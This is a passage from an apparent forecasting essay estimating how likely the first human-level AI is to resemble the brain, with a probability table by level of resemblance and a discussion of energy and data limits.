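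An earlier date for AI has a larger effect. If the median date for AI is 2035, with a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance that emulation comes first falls to about 10%, even with no correlation between the two arrival dates.

The arrival dates of AGI and whole brain emulation are probably positively correlated, because cheaper computing would bring both forward and a long economic slump would delay both. AI would also speed up emulation directly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation could follow several years after AGI. Suppose emulation would arrive in 2064 without AGI's help, but AGI arrives in 2035 and brings it forward to 2042. The forecast for emulation is then 22 years earlier, but emulation still comes second.

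### The chances at each level of resemblance

The figures below are rough judgements about the first AI to match humans at desk work. They overlap because an emulation would count at several levels.

| Level | What would count | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Living neurons do most of the computing | Under 1% | Cultures of neurons can play simple video games but have shown no general ability |
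| Cells | Spiking units modelled on neurons | 5% | No spiking network comes near the leading language models |
| Wiring | Connections that follow a human or animal connectome | 2% | Even the optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s |
| Learning rules | A rule taken from synapses does most of the learning | 10% | Models still lack lifelong learning, which brains have |
| Internal representations | Some patterns that also occur in brains | 90% | Language models already have some, though nobody copied them |
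| Behaviour | Work like a skilled person's | Nearly 100% | The definition requires it |

The chance that engineers copy the brain at the level of cells, wiring or learning rules is therefore a little over 10%. It would be higher if the definition included physical work, where progress has been slower and animals are much further ahead of machines.

### What would raise the chances

Brain-like AI would benefit most from a long stall in ordinary AI, which would give neuroscience time to catch up and companies a reason to fund the brain-like approach. There was little sign of such a stall in 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and one new model had already reached that level. However, these are mostly software tasks, and a model could keep improving at them without becoming able to remember mistakes it made a month earlier.

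Power could become a limit fairly soon. If the computing used for training keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, a run that took 2.8 GWh in 2025 would take about 1,800 times as much energy five years later, or 5,200 GWh. Over 100 days, that is more than 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce the figure, but growth at this rate can't last for decades. A power shortage would encourage the use of anything that saves energy, though, and less precise arithmetic has so far been much easier to adopt than computing with spikes.

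A shortage of data would favour brain-like designs more clearly, since people need much less data to learn. Developers can get around the shortage in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. They can't do this for skills like running a company, where each attempt takes years and a computer can't check the result.

The most direct evidence that brain-like minds will come first would be a learning method from neuroscience that beat backpropagation on standard tests, using the same data and a similar amount of computation. Nobody had found one by October 2026. Olin-Ammentorp, who wants AI to borrow more from biology, concedes that people may question how much such ideas have influenced modern AI.
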